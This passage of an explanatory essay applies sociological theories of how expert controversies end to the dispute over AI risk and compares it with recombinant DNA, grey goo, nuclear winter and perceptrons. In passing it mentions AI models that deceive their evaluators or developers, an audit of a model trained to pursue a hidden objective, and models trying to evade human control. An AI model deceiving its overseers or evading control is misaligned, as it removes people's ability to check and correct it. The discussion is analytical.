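In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. A short preamble listed reasons for concern, including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and dignity, risks to national security, and extinction, and people could sign for any of them.

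More than 100,000 people signed the superintelligence statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bannon and Rice probably disagree about why superintelligence would be bad, which makes the statement a nearly pure example of an incompletely theorized agreement. It united parts of the political left and right far better than the earlier extinction statement had.

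The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign this statement, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. All three had signed the extinction statement, which called for treating that risk as a priority. Gebru and Bender, the best-known critics from AI ethics, were not among the prominent signatories either, even though the preamble used some of the ethics community's vocabulary and the demand for public consent resembled their own complaint that a few companies decide for everyone.

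Gebru and Bender's absence is easy to understand. They had called powerful digital minds imaginary in 2023, and a ban on superintelligence would not affect any product on sale when it was proposed. Signatories to such an agreement need not give their reasons, but they must believe there is something to prohibit. Gebru and Bender could more easily have accepted a demand for outside audits or for companies to disclose their training data, though it would presumably have attracted far fewer celebrities.

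## How do sociologists of science explain the end of an expert dispute?

A controversy can end when people support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could with a ban on superintelligence. Most of the other ways a controversy can end also don't require anyone to be right.

### Five kinds of closure

Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), in *Scientific controversies*, collected case studies of how disputes over science and technology end. In the opening chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp complains that the word "closure" covers both a final resolution and an ending that stops short of the truth. He separates five meanings, and the AI dispute already has small examples of most of them:

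| Kind of closure | What ends the dispute | Nearest example in the AI dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence or reasoning shows that one side is right | AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, so nobody can still argue that they won't |
| Consensus | Nearly everyone comes to hold one view, for good reasons or bad | None on extinction |
| Procedure | A court, regulator or elected official with accepted authority decides | Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 |
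| Negotiation | The parties accept a compromise | New York's RAISE Act passed into law without its ban on unreasonably risky models |
| Natural death | People lose interest | The 2023 demand for a six-month pause lapsed when the laboratories carried on |

Procedure and negotiation can settle what the law requires without changing what anyone believes, and the settlement may not last. For example, California's legislature passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047.

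Sound argument could settle the question of extinction more easily for one side than for the other. A catastrophe would prove the long-range position right, though few people might survive it. No number of years without one would prove the position wrong, because its holders can always say that AI isn't powerful enough yet. The sceptics could win by sound argument only if somebody found a convincing theory of why advanced AI will stay under control. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration put the chance that experts would agree on a solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%.

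### When the test is also in dispute

The sociologist Harry Collins explained in *Changing Order* (1985) why experiments often fail to end a controversy. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked, and the obvious way to check a detector is to see whether it picks up gravitational waves. But they had built the detectors to find out whether there were any waves of that strength to pick up. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

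Some experiments avoid this problem. Collins also studied physicists building a new kind of laser, who knew one worked when its beam vaporised concrete. Tests of what AI can do are mostly like the laser, since a model either solves the Olympiad problem or doesn't. Tests of whether a model would act against its developers are more like Weber's bars, and each side tends to trust the tests that give the answer it expected. If an evaluator looks for deception and finds none, the model may be honest or the test may be too weak. If she finds some, a sceptic can say that her artificial set-up provoked it.

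Physicists partly escaped the regress by calibration. They fed pulses of known strength into the detectors and compared how well each detector registered them. In a similar test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. This is good evidence that an audit can find a planted fault. Its ability to find an unplanted fault in a much more capable model depends on how closely that fault resembles the planted one. Collins made the same point about the artificial pulses, which physicists had to assume behaved like gravitational waves.

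The regress is worse for a danger that has never occurred, because researchers have no real case to calibrate against. Physicists at least had general relativity, which implied that gravitational waves should be far weaker than Weber's signals. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how likely a very capable AI system is to seek power. Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and they also disagree about how much a small incident reveals about a large one.

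Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian of physics, thought Collins had made the regress sound harder to escape than it was. Weber's critics found an error in his computer program. He had also reported matching signals in two sets of recordings that turned out to be four hours apart. Physicists could reject his result for these reasons without knowing what a perfect detector would show. (A far more sensitive instrument first detected gravitational waves in 2015.) AI researchers can make similar checks. They can reword the instructions to see whether a model still deceives people, and can throw out badly designed tests whichever side the results favour. That should narrow the dispute about present models, but it won't show what a superintelligent model would do.

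### Boundary work

Experts who can't refute their opponents may try to disqualify them. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that scientists regularly drew a public line between science and non-science where it helped them, even though philosophers couldn't agree on what separates the two. He expected this boundary work when scientists want authority over something another profession controls, want to exclude rivals who also claim to be scientists, or want to keep outsiders from controlling their research.

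Gieryn's first case is the physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support for science in Victorian England. His two obstacles were the Church and the engineers. Against the clergy, he described science as useful and based on observable facts. But engineers were useful too, and many people believed they had built the railways and telegraphs without much help from scientists. Against the engineers, Tyndall described science as theoretical and valuable for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*. Science is both practical and theoretical, so Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of dishonesty for choosing whichever description made the better contrast.

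People on both sides of the AI dispute have a similar choice. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented safety to machine-learning researchers as a matter for experiments, while defenders of the extinction argument say it would be foolish to wait for experimental proof. Ethics researchers emphasise their measurements when arguing with people who fear extinction, but history and judgement when arguing with engineers who would reduce fairness to a formula.

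Gieryn's second case is a closer parallel. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe and other phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. The city's anatomists and their allies objected mainly that Combe had a religious and political mission, that his theory was too vague for any measurement to refute, and that he bypassed the experts to appeal to the public. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted him, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He also said that the experts couldn't judge him fairly because most had already expressed contempt for his subject.

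Critics of AI safety make all three complaints. Gebru and Torres trace the field to a quasi-religious movement, Mittelstadt and Wachter called Hinton's warnings science fiction presented as science, and others object to the open letters and popular books. So far, though, AI safety has fared much better than phrenology. Combe failed to get a chair at the university, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a phrenological section, while AI safety has government institutes and accounts for about one in sixteen papers at the big AI conferences.

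However, Gieryn adds that physiologists and psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to their profession. Something similar may have happened to AI safety. Machine learning researchers have taken over the parts of AI safety that suit their methods, such as interpretability and red-teaming, while their conferences publish very little on scheming or control.

Gieryn's last case concerns outside control of science. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences answered that universities produced basic knowledge and that the damaging leaks came from other sources, such as equipment sales and espionage. It also reminded legislators that American technology depended on this basic research. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2022, when it told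 EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, which left the risk with whoever used the model.

Boundary work explains much of the language of the AI dispute, but it doesn't predict who will win and has no bearing on who is right. The Edinburgh anatomists who opposed phrenology were protecting their own positions, but they were also right that it was false.

### Experts whom governments consult

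Political scientists have a theory about when experts get their way with governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem;
3. standards for judging what counts as knowledge;
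4. a common policy project.

Haas's theory has three stages. Governments face a problem they don't understand, often after a crisis or shock has upset their routines. They turn to experts, whose explanations of the causes influence what governments think their interests are. The experts or their allies then gain positions in ministries and international bodies, and their view persists there after the shock has passed.

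Britain's path from the shock of ChatGPT to a permanent AI institute fits this sequence well. Haas also notes that experts can cause a shock themselves by publishing an alarming report, and the extinction statement was partly meant to do that.

AI safety less clearly meets his definition. Its members broadly share a goal, and many support testing and disclosure, but they agree less in their causal beliefs. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration put the probability of existential catastrophe anywhere from 2.4% to 55%. The field also has no agreed standard for what counts as evidence of a dangerous aim. Ahmed and colleagues, who studied AI safety as an epistemic community, used the term more loosely.

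Later and parallel work makes the definition easier to satisfy. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes the American experts who spread the idea of nuclear arms control as several factions with some common ground against their rivals. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that researchers have applied the concept too narrowly to groups of scientists. A network of engineers, lawyers and officials with a few shared proposals could therefore qualify. But the more factions a network contains, the less able it is to offer the single account of causes and effects that Haas thinks governments want from experts.

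Haas writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments tend to decide on political grounds more than technical ones. AI policy since 2023 fits this pattern. The subject of the summits changed with the host, American policy changed with the president, and no new finding about AI accounts for either change. Haas also warns that politicians who ask experts for probabilities may use them to justify waiting. An estimated 10% chance of extinction, with a range from almost nothing to 70%, is easy to use in this way.

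He suggests a test for telling an epistemic community from an interest group. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, while an interest group would carry on. Neither the safety community nor the ethics community has faced this test in full. The three concerned forecasters lowered their estimates in 2023 because governments had started to respond, which is a small sign that some people in AI safety would pass it.

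### Movements and promises

The theories so far start from an existing controversy. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, ask how a group of researchers with an unpopular programme becomes an established field. Drawing on studies of protest movements, they define a scientific movement as a temporary collective effort to pursue a research programme that others in the field resist. Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are dissatisfied with the field. Its success then depends on resources, on places where members can meet and keep in touch with possible recruits, and on presenting its ideas in a way that matters to the people it wants to win over.

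Both AI communities can be checked against these conditions:

| Condition | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| High-status people with a complaint | Not at first. Yudkowsky was self-taught, and Russell, Bengio and Hinton joined later | Early members worked at places such as MIT and Microsoft |
| Resources | A few very large donors, and jobs at AI companies | Universities and many smaller grants |
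| Places to recruit | LessWrong, campus groups, training programmes | Workshops from 2014, then the FAccT conference |
| Ideas that matter to the field | Accidents in ordinary machine learning | Measurable errors in products on sale |

Frickel and Gross's theory fits AI safety well except at the start, because the field existed for well over a decade before it had many eminent supporters. This doesn't refute them, since they only say that such supporters make a movement more likely. AI safety remained marginal among machine-learning researchers until the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, which gave it money, respected allies and a place to recruit at about the same time. This timing may support their theory.

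Because both communities meet the conditions, the theory predicts that both should grow, and both did, but it can't predict which will have more influence. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, makes the related criticism that Frickel and Gross list favourable conditions but give few details about how particular institutions and networks produce change. Without those details, it's hard to tell whether funding caused AI safety's growth or followed its success.

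Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed Frickel about the theory in 2014 and later ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance. In the interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked who might use such research. Frickel suggested academics who wanted to change the direction of their field, especially those who took comfort in the "largely mistaken belief that science is driven by the best new ideas". In his view, the ideas that win are those whose supporters organise networks and alliances. His example was climate change, where opponents of the science organised first and scientists had to organise in response. The interview does not discuss AI, and it does not show that the theory guided the grants. But someone applying the theory would invest in things like courses, fellowships and career advice.

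Movements also compete over what people expect of the future, and sociologists of expectations study how claims about what a technology will do affect what people do now. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how researchers promise that something will be possible, funders and companies put the promise on their agendas, and researchers are then required to fulfil it. Companies that doubt the promise join in anyway because they fear a rival will get there first. In a 2006 review, Mads Borup and colleagues wrote that expectations are "performative", meaning they help bring about what they describe. For instance, chip makers planned their products around Gordon Moore's forecast of how fast chips would improve, which helped keep the forecast accurate.

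For a while, fears work the same way as promises. They attract money from funders such as Coefficient Giving for people who study and publicise the danger, and *Nature*'s editors worried that they would also speed up the AI race. But acting on a promise tends to make it come true, whereas acting on a warning may prevent the event and make the warning look mistaken. If nothing terrible has happened by 2035, one side will credit the precautions and the other will say there was nothing to prevent.

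The approach also predicts that a position will lose support when its expectations fail. Tying a public position to near dates makes it easier to fund, but also easier to discredit if the dates pass. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, said in their late-2026 update that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. If none exists by the start of 2028, some of their supporters will probably lose interest, even though the argument about loss of control never depended on that date.

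### Manufactured doubt

Some disputes continue in public after researchers have settled them. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) explains how this happened with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". The companies only needed the safety of cigarettes to look like an open question, so they paid for research that pointed to other causes of disease and asked journalists for balanced coverage. Oreskes and Conway found that a few physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, went on to contest the evidence on several unrelated dangers. Their opposition to government regulation linked these causes.

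Either side of the AI dispute could use this history against the other. People who fear extinction might say that the industry encourages scepticism to avoid regulation, while people who care most about present harms might say that it encourages fear of extinction to distract from those harms.

Neither version fits very well, mainly because manufactured doubt needs an existing consensus to cast doubt on. *Clouding climate science* (Light, Theis and colleagues, 2023) compares the professional networks of climate scientists who accept the consensus with those of scientists who reject it. Researchers can't be divided into two such groups on extinction by AI, because their estimates are spread across the whole range. Half the profession puts the probability below 10%, so doubt about it is ordinary scientific disagreement.

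AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco firms, which publicly denied that their product was dangerous. Anthropic told investors that its own technology might pose existential risks. Nobody seems to have shown that industry money explains the views of academic sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. On the other side of the dispute, some philanthropists who fund safety research have investments in AI companies, but some of those companies' harshest critics come from the safety community.

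The comparison works best for present harms, where the evidence is already strong. Google put pressure on its own researchers over "Stochastic Parrots", and the Abdallas compared Big Tech to Big Tobacco in the title of their paper on AI professors' funding. But pressure on a company's own staff falls short of a campaign to mislead the public, and a company that disputes a finding may have a valid objection, as the maker of COMPAS did.

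The theory could still become relevant to long-range risk. If independent evaluators came to agree that certain models try to evade human control, and the companies responded by paying for studies that found otherwise, the dispute would closely resemble what Oreskes and Conway describe.

### Measuring consensus from citations

Most of these theories require somebody to judge whether a consensus exists, and in a heated dispute people will disagree about that too. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to detect consensus without asking experts. They borrowed the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea of a "black box", a claim that scientists use without reexamining whether it is true. While a claim is in dispute, papers on it should mostly cite papers from the same camp. Once the claim becomes a black box, everyone can cite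 the same work, and the division into camps should fade from the citations.

Shwed and Bearman collected the papers on one question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and linked any two when one cited the other. They did this for successive periods and measured how sharply each network divided into groups. The measure is called modularity:

Q = Σ[L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network. For each group, L is the number of links between its members, and d is the total from adding up each member's links. L/m is the share of all links inside the group. The second term is the share expected there if every paper kept its number of links but connected to others at random. The formula subtracts the second term from the first and adds up the results for all groups. A high Q means that papers link within their own group much more than they would by chance.

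Suppose six papers form two groups of three, where every paper links to the other two in its group and a single link joins the groups. There are seven links, so m = 7. Each group has three internal links, so L = 3. Adding up the links of each paper in a group gives d = 7, because each internal link is counted twice and the joining link once. Each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179, and the two together give Q ≈ 0.36.

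If every paper is also linked to every paper in the other group, there are eight more links, so m = 15. L is still 3, but d rises to 15 because each of the three members now has five links. Each group contributes 3/15 − (15/30)² = 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so Q is −0.1. The two groups now have fewer internal links than expected by chance, so dividing the papers this way no longer makes sense. Software that looks for the best division would put all six papers in one group, for which Q is 0.

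In the cases Shwed and Bearman studied, internal divisions became less important to the network as a consensus formed. They tested the method on questions that science has since settled, including whether smoking and coffee cause cancer (only smoking does). There were six such cases, according to the project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. They then applied the method to two questions that were still in dispute, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

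The cases followed three patterns. On climate change, researchers settled questions quickly and moved on to new ones, which Shwed and Bearman call a spiral. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical and kept returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was flat, because scientists weren't divided but kept having to answer outside critics.

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats every citation as a friendly link and a missing citation as disagreement, even though scientists also cite papers to attack them. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert knowledge, and the method would then lose its main advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion.

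Modularity can also rise for reasons unrelated to disagreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that it generally rose in HIV/AIDS research between 1988 and 2008, presumably because researchers were specialising, and that it dropped sharply when the journals began to label their articles by discipline. The number of groups also affects modularity. *The network structure of scientific revolutions* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses modules to represent paradigms, the frameworks within which scientists work, and two paradigms can coexist for a long time without dispute.

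The main studies of the AI literature don't use Shwed and Bearman's method, but Roytburg and Miller's percentages are enough to calculate a modularity for their co-authorship network. About 47% of the links joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers and 17% crossed between the fields, which gives a Q of about 0.32. That is close to the first example above, but it can't show whether the fields are coming to agree, because it covers only one period and measures collaboration between two fields rather than opinion on any one claim.

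Applying the method to AI risk would also run into Bruggeman and colleagues' objection. The 2023 pause letter cited in support "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors disowned the letter within days. A citation network that included both would record this citation as a link between the two sides. Missing citations would be just as hard to interpret, since around 95% of safety and ethics papers ignore the other field. To get a meaningful result, researchers would have to choose a narrow, disputed claim, such as whether ordinary training can produce a model that deceives its makers, and follow the papers on it for several years. They would also need to find a way to include blog posts, or they would miss much of one side's argument.

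## How did earlier disputes over distant technological dangers end?

Theories about how disputes end are easier to judge against disputes old enough for later evidence to have come in. Three such disputes were about dangers nobody had seen: engineered microbes, self-replicating machines, and a frozen climate after nuclear war. A fourth was about a technology's promise rather than its danger, as AI researchers in the 1960s argued over whether networks of artificial neurons could ever do much, and most wrongly concluded that they couldn't.

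### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from unrelated species and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out, and Berg put off the experiment. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, nobody knew whether such organisms would endanger public health, or whether the technique would eventually lead to the genetic engineering of people.

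Some scientists thought caution would hold back research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told a meeting in 1973 that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, so "it behooves us to accept some risk". But in July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the request.

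About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that they could barely estimate the risks. They recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, which scientists could relax as they learned more. For the safest experiments, laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench were enough. The most dangerous needed air locks, showers and filtered air. A few, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, had to wait. The participants also wanted experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, as a biological barrier.

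The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation had supported the organising committee. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines modelled on the committee's proposals, and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. The guidelines were voluntary for companies. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting them proceed with extra safeguards. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

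Evidence then began to replace guesswork. In 1977 infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not start an epidemic. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them, but the mice almost never became infected. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

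Half a century of experiments has supported that decision. Laboratories worldwide have made recombinant bacteria without causing the epidemics people feared. This doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, since nobody had the evidence in 1974. These experiments also provide little evidence about the risks of work on dangerous germs, which participants at Asilomar had wanted to defer. Scientists were still arguing about such work in the 2010s, after two laboratories made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets through the air.

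The organisers limited Asilomar to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. This narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days. But the public was already worried about human genetic engineering, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows from press coverage of the early 1970s, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Biological weapons had a separate forum in the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, which Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* came into effect a month after the meeting. Human genetic engineering had no such forum, and the issue returned in 2015, when scientists called for a halt to heritable changes to human embryos. Three years later, a Chinese researcher announced the birth of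 gene-edited twins.

### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines so small that they could build things molecule by molecule, including other assemblers. He warned that if they escaped, they might turn the living world into copies of themselves, an outcome he called "grey goo".

The promise and the danger both depended on self-replication. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Rice University, illustrated why in Scientific American in 2001. An ounce of material might contain 6 × 10²³ atoms, so an assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make it. But if the assembler itself consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. After a minute of doubling there would be 2⁶⁰ assemblers, about a billion billion, and together they could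 make the ounce in under a thousandth of a second.

Smalley didn't believe any of this could happen. He argued that to put one atom in place, a machine would need fingers to control all the atoms around it at the same time. There wouldn't be room for that many fingers, he said, and the atoms would stick to them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, answered that Drexler had never proposed such "magic fingers", and that cells already build proteins with ribosomes, which are molecular machines without fingers.

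Drexler and Smalley had their last exchange in a chemistry magazine in December 2003. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced them as two of the field's biggest advocates. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he said these work in water, where nobody could make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler replied that he meant dry factories with conveyor belts. Smalley ended by telling him, "You and people around you have scared our children."

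Neither side could settle the matter by experiment, because nobody had built an assembler or knew how to start. An article in The New Atlantis that was sympathetic to Drexler claimed that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against his ideas. That is weak support for a machine, since engineers can fail to refute a design and still have no reason to think it will work.

Chemists had a financial reason to distance themselves from Drexler. In January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, with nearly $500 million planned for its first year. That April, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired that humanity should give up research on self-replicating machines. Researchers hoping to make better coatings and drugs did not want politicians to associate their work with grey goo when considering the budget.

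Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version had called for a study of whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process familiar to chemists in which molecules arrange themselves. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described this as a national policy that excluded Drexler's goals. In The New Atlantis's view, lawmakers had been picturing those goals when they voted for the money, which would mean that Drexler's ideas helped secure funding for a programme that excluded them.

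Official reports then shifted the discussion to other risks. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and recommended studying whether tiny particles were toxic. The same year Drexler co-wrote a paper arguing that useful molecular factories would not need to replicate freely, so grey goo was unlikely to happen by accident. A 2006 report by the US National Research Council said that nobody could reliably predict what such factories might achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental results.

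No one has built a general-purpose assembler since. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s, but there is no sign of it. This lack of progress supports the British judgement about the foreseeable future, but it doesn't prove Smalley's stronger claim that assemblers are impossible. It is also weaker evidence because few funders supported the attempt.

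### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published *Nuclear winter* (Turco et al., 1983). They calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war lowered the temperature on land to about −20°C within a month. They also found that even a 100-megaton war could severely affect the climate.

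Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air over land. It left out the oceans, which store heat and would keep the continents warmer, and it couldn't show how winds would spread the smoke. The scientists acknowledged large uncertainties, but the publicity gave them little attention. Sagan described the findings in the Sunday magazine *Parade* weeks before the scientific paper appeared. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes a suggestion that the American invasion of Grenada helped the story get coverage, because reporters who could see very little on the island "had to come back and write about something else".

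The research was politically awkward from the start. Three of its authors worked at a NASA laboratory whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration, and according to Smithsonian Magazine he dropped his objections only after Sagan called him. Sagan then argued for cutting the world's arsenals below the number of warheads that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put at 500 to 2,000. His opponents said he had wanted disarmament all along.

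*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) found that governments also used the theory to support what they already believed. Soviet officials cited it as a reason for Washington to accept their arms control proposals, and Reagan cited it in favour of missile defence. The Pentagon, which Congress had ordered to review the research, concluded in 1985 that it only strengthened the case for preventing war through deterrence.

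Models that included oceans and winds produced milder results. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". They still expected the smoke to damage harvests, even in countries that had stayed out of the war. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn", and some wrongly took the whole idea to be discredited. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, has tried to correct that misreading.

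The dispute over nuclear winter faded without a finding that settled it. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies from this era, which had support from several governments, including from the US Defense Nuclear Agency and Department of Energy. Most found significant global effects, and models of the early 1990s still predicted that the land would cool by 10 to 20°C. But research had practically stopped by 1994. The Cold War was over, a large nuclear exchange seemed unlikely, and nobody had agreed what to do about the danger short of giving up most of the weapons.

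The debate over nuclear winter resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock, Brian Toon and colleagues modeled a smaller, hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. They found that it would cool the world by about 1.25°C for years and reduce rainfall by a tenth. They also used a modern climate model to repeat the old scenario of a war between the superpowers. In that simulation, the average temperature fell by 7 to 8°C, at least as much as the difference between today's climate and the last ice age.

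In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. An earlier study had used the same climate model and found up to 1.6°C of cooling, so the model didn't explain the difference. The two teams disagreed about how much there is to burn in a South Asian city and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm, which would carry the smoke high enough to stay in the atmosphere. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but for a shorter time than in the earlier study.

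The sources of funding had changed by then. The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies, while Open Philanthropy, a Swiss government task force on disarmament and a group of Swedish doctors opposed to nuclear weapons funded some of the other studies. The funders alone don't explain the results, because the two weapons laboratories disagreed even though the same agency paid for their work.

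Congress ordered a new assessment in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, especially about the fires and how people would respond. It recommended that researchers systematically compare their models. Ross (2025) described scientists as divided in the title of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* The later evidence therefore supports the critics of 1986 on the most extreme temperatures, but it does not support the governments that stopped studying the question.

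### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections after each mistake. Rosenblatt's rivals in symbolic AI wrote programs that reasoned with explicit rules. Two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, spent years studying mathematically what perceptrons could not do, partly because they thought research money was being wasted on the machines. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reconstructed the dispute from documents and interviews with people on both sides.

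An example shows the kind of limit that Minsky and Papert studied. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold t.

- For inputs 0 and 0 the answer must be "no", so t cannot be below 0.
- For 1 and 0, and for 0 and 1, the answer must be "yes", so a and b must each be greater than t.
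- For 1 and 1 the answer must be "no", so a + b cannot be greater than t.

If a and b are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so no amount of training can meet the last requirement. Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs "yes" when only the first unit is active.

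Rosenblatt's side knew that extra layers would help, but nobody had a good way to train them. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert called this an important research problem and also gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Their proofs covered only simple perceptrons, but most AI researchers took the book to show that neural networks as a whole were a dead end.

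Olazaran argues that the controversy ended more because of power than because of proof. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give millions and backed symbolic AI. Two other leading groups had left the field before the book came out. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that enthusiasts did not consider a single-layer machine a typical perceptron, but few people were left to take up the argument. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident the following year.

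In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train neural networks with several layers. Their method, back-propagation, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Research on neural networks grew very quickly over the next two years. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s but met with resistance, which supports Olazaran's point that a good idea also needs supporters. Papert (1988) complained that AI researchers had wrongly used the book as proof that neural networks were bad in general, though he admitted that he was not a neutral observer.

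The verdict of 1969 now looks badly wrong, since every frontier AI model is a neural network with many layers. But Olazaran goes too far when he treats technical superiority only as a result of winning a controversy and never as a cause. Neural networks came back because of a method that worked, and they later took over the field with far more computing power than Rosenblatt could have bought. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's navy funding, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless in the 1960s. Funders may have been right to stop paying for one, even though researchers were wrong about neural networks.

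### Four kinds of ending

In terms of Beauchamp's kinds of closure, the disputes ended as follows:

| Dispute | Kind of closure | Who could bring it about | Did later evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
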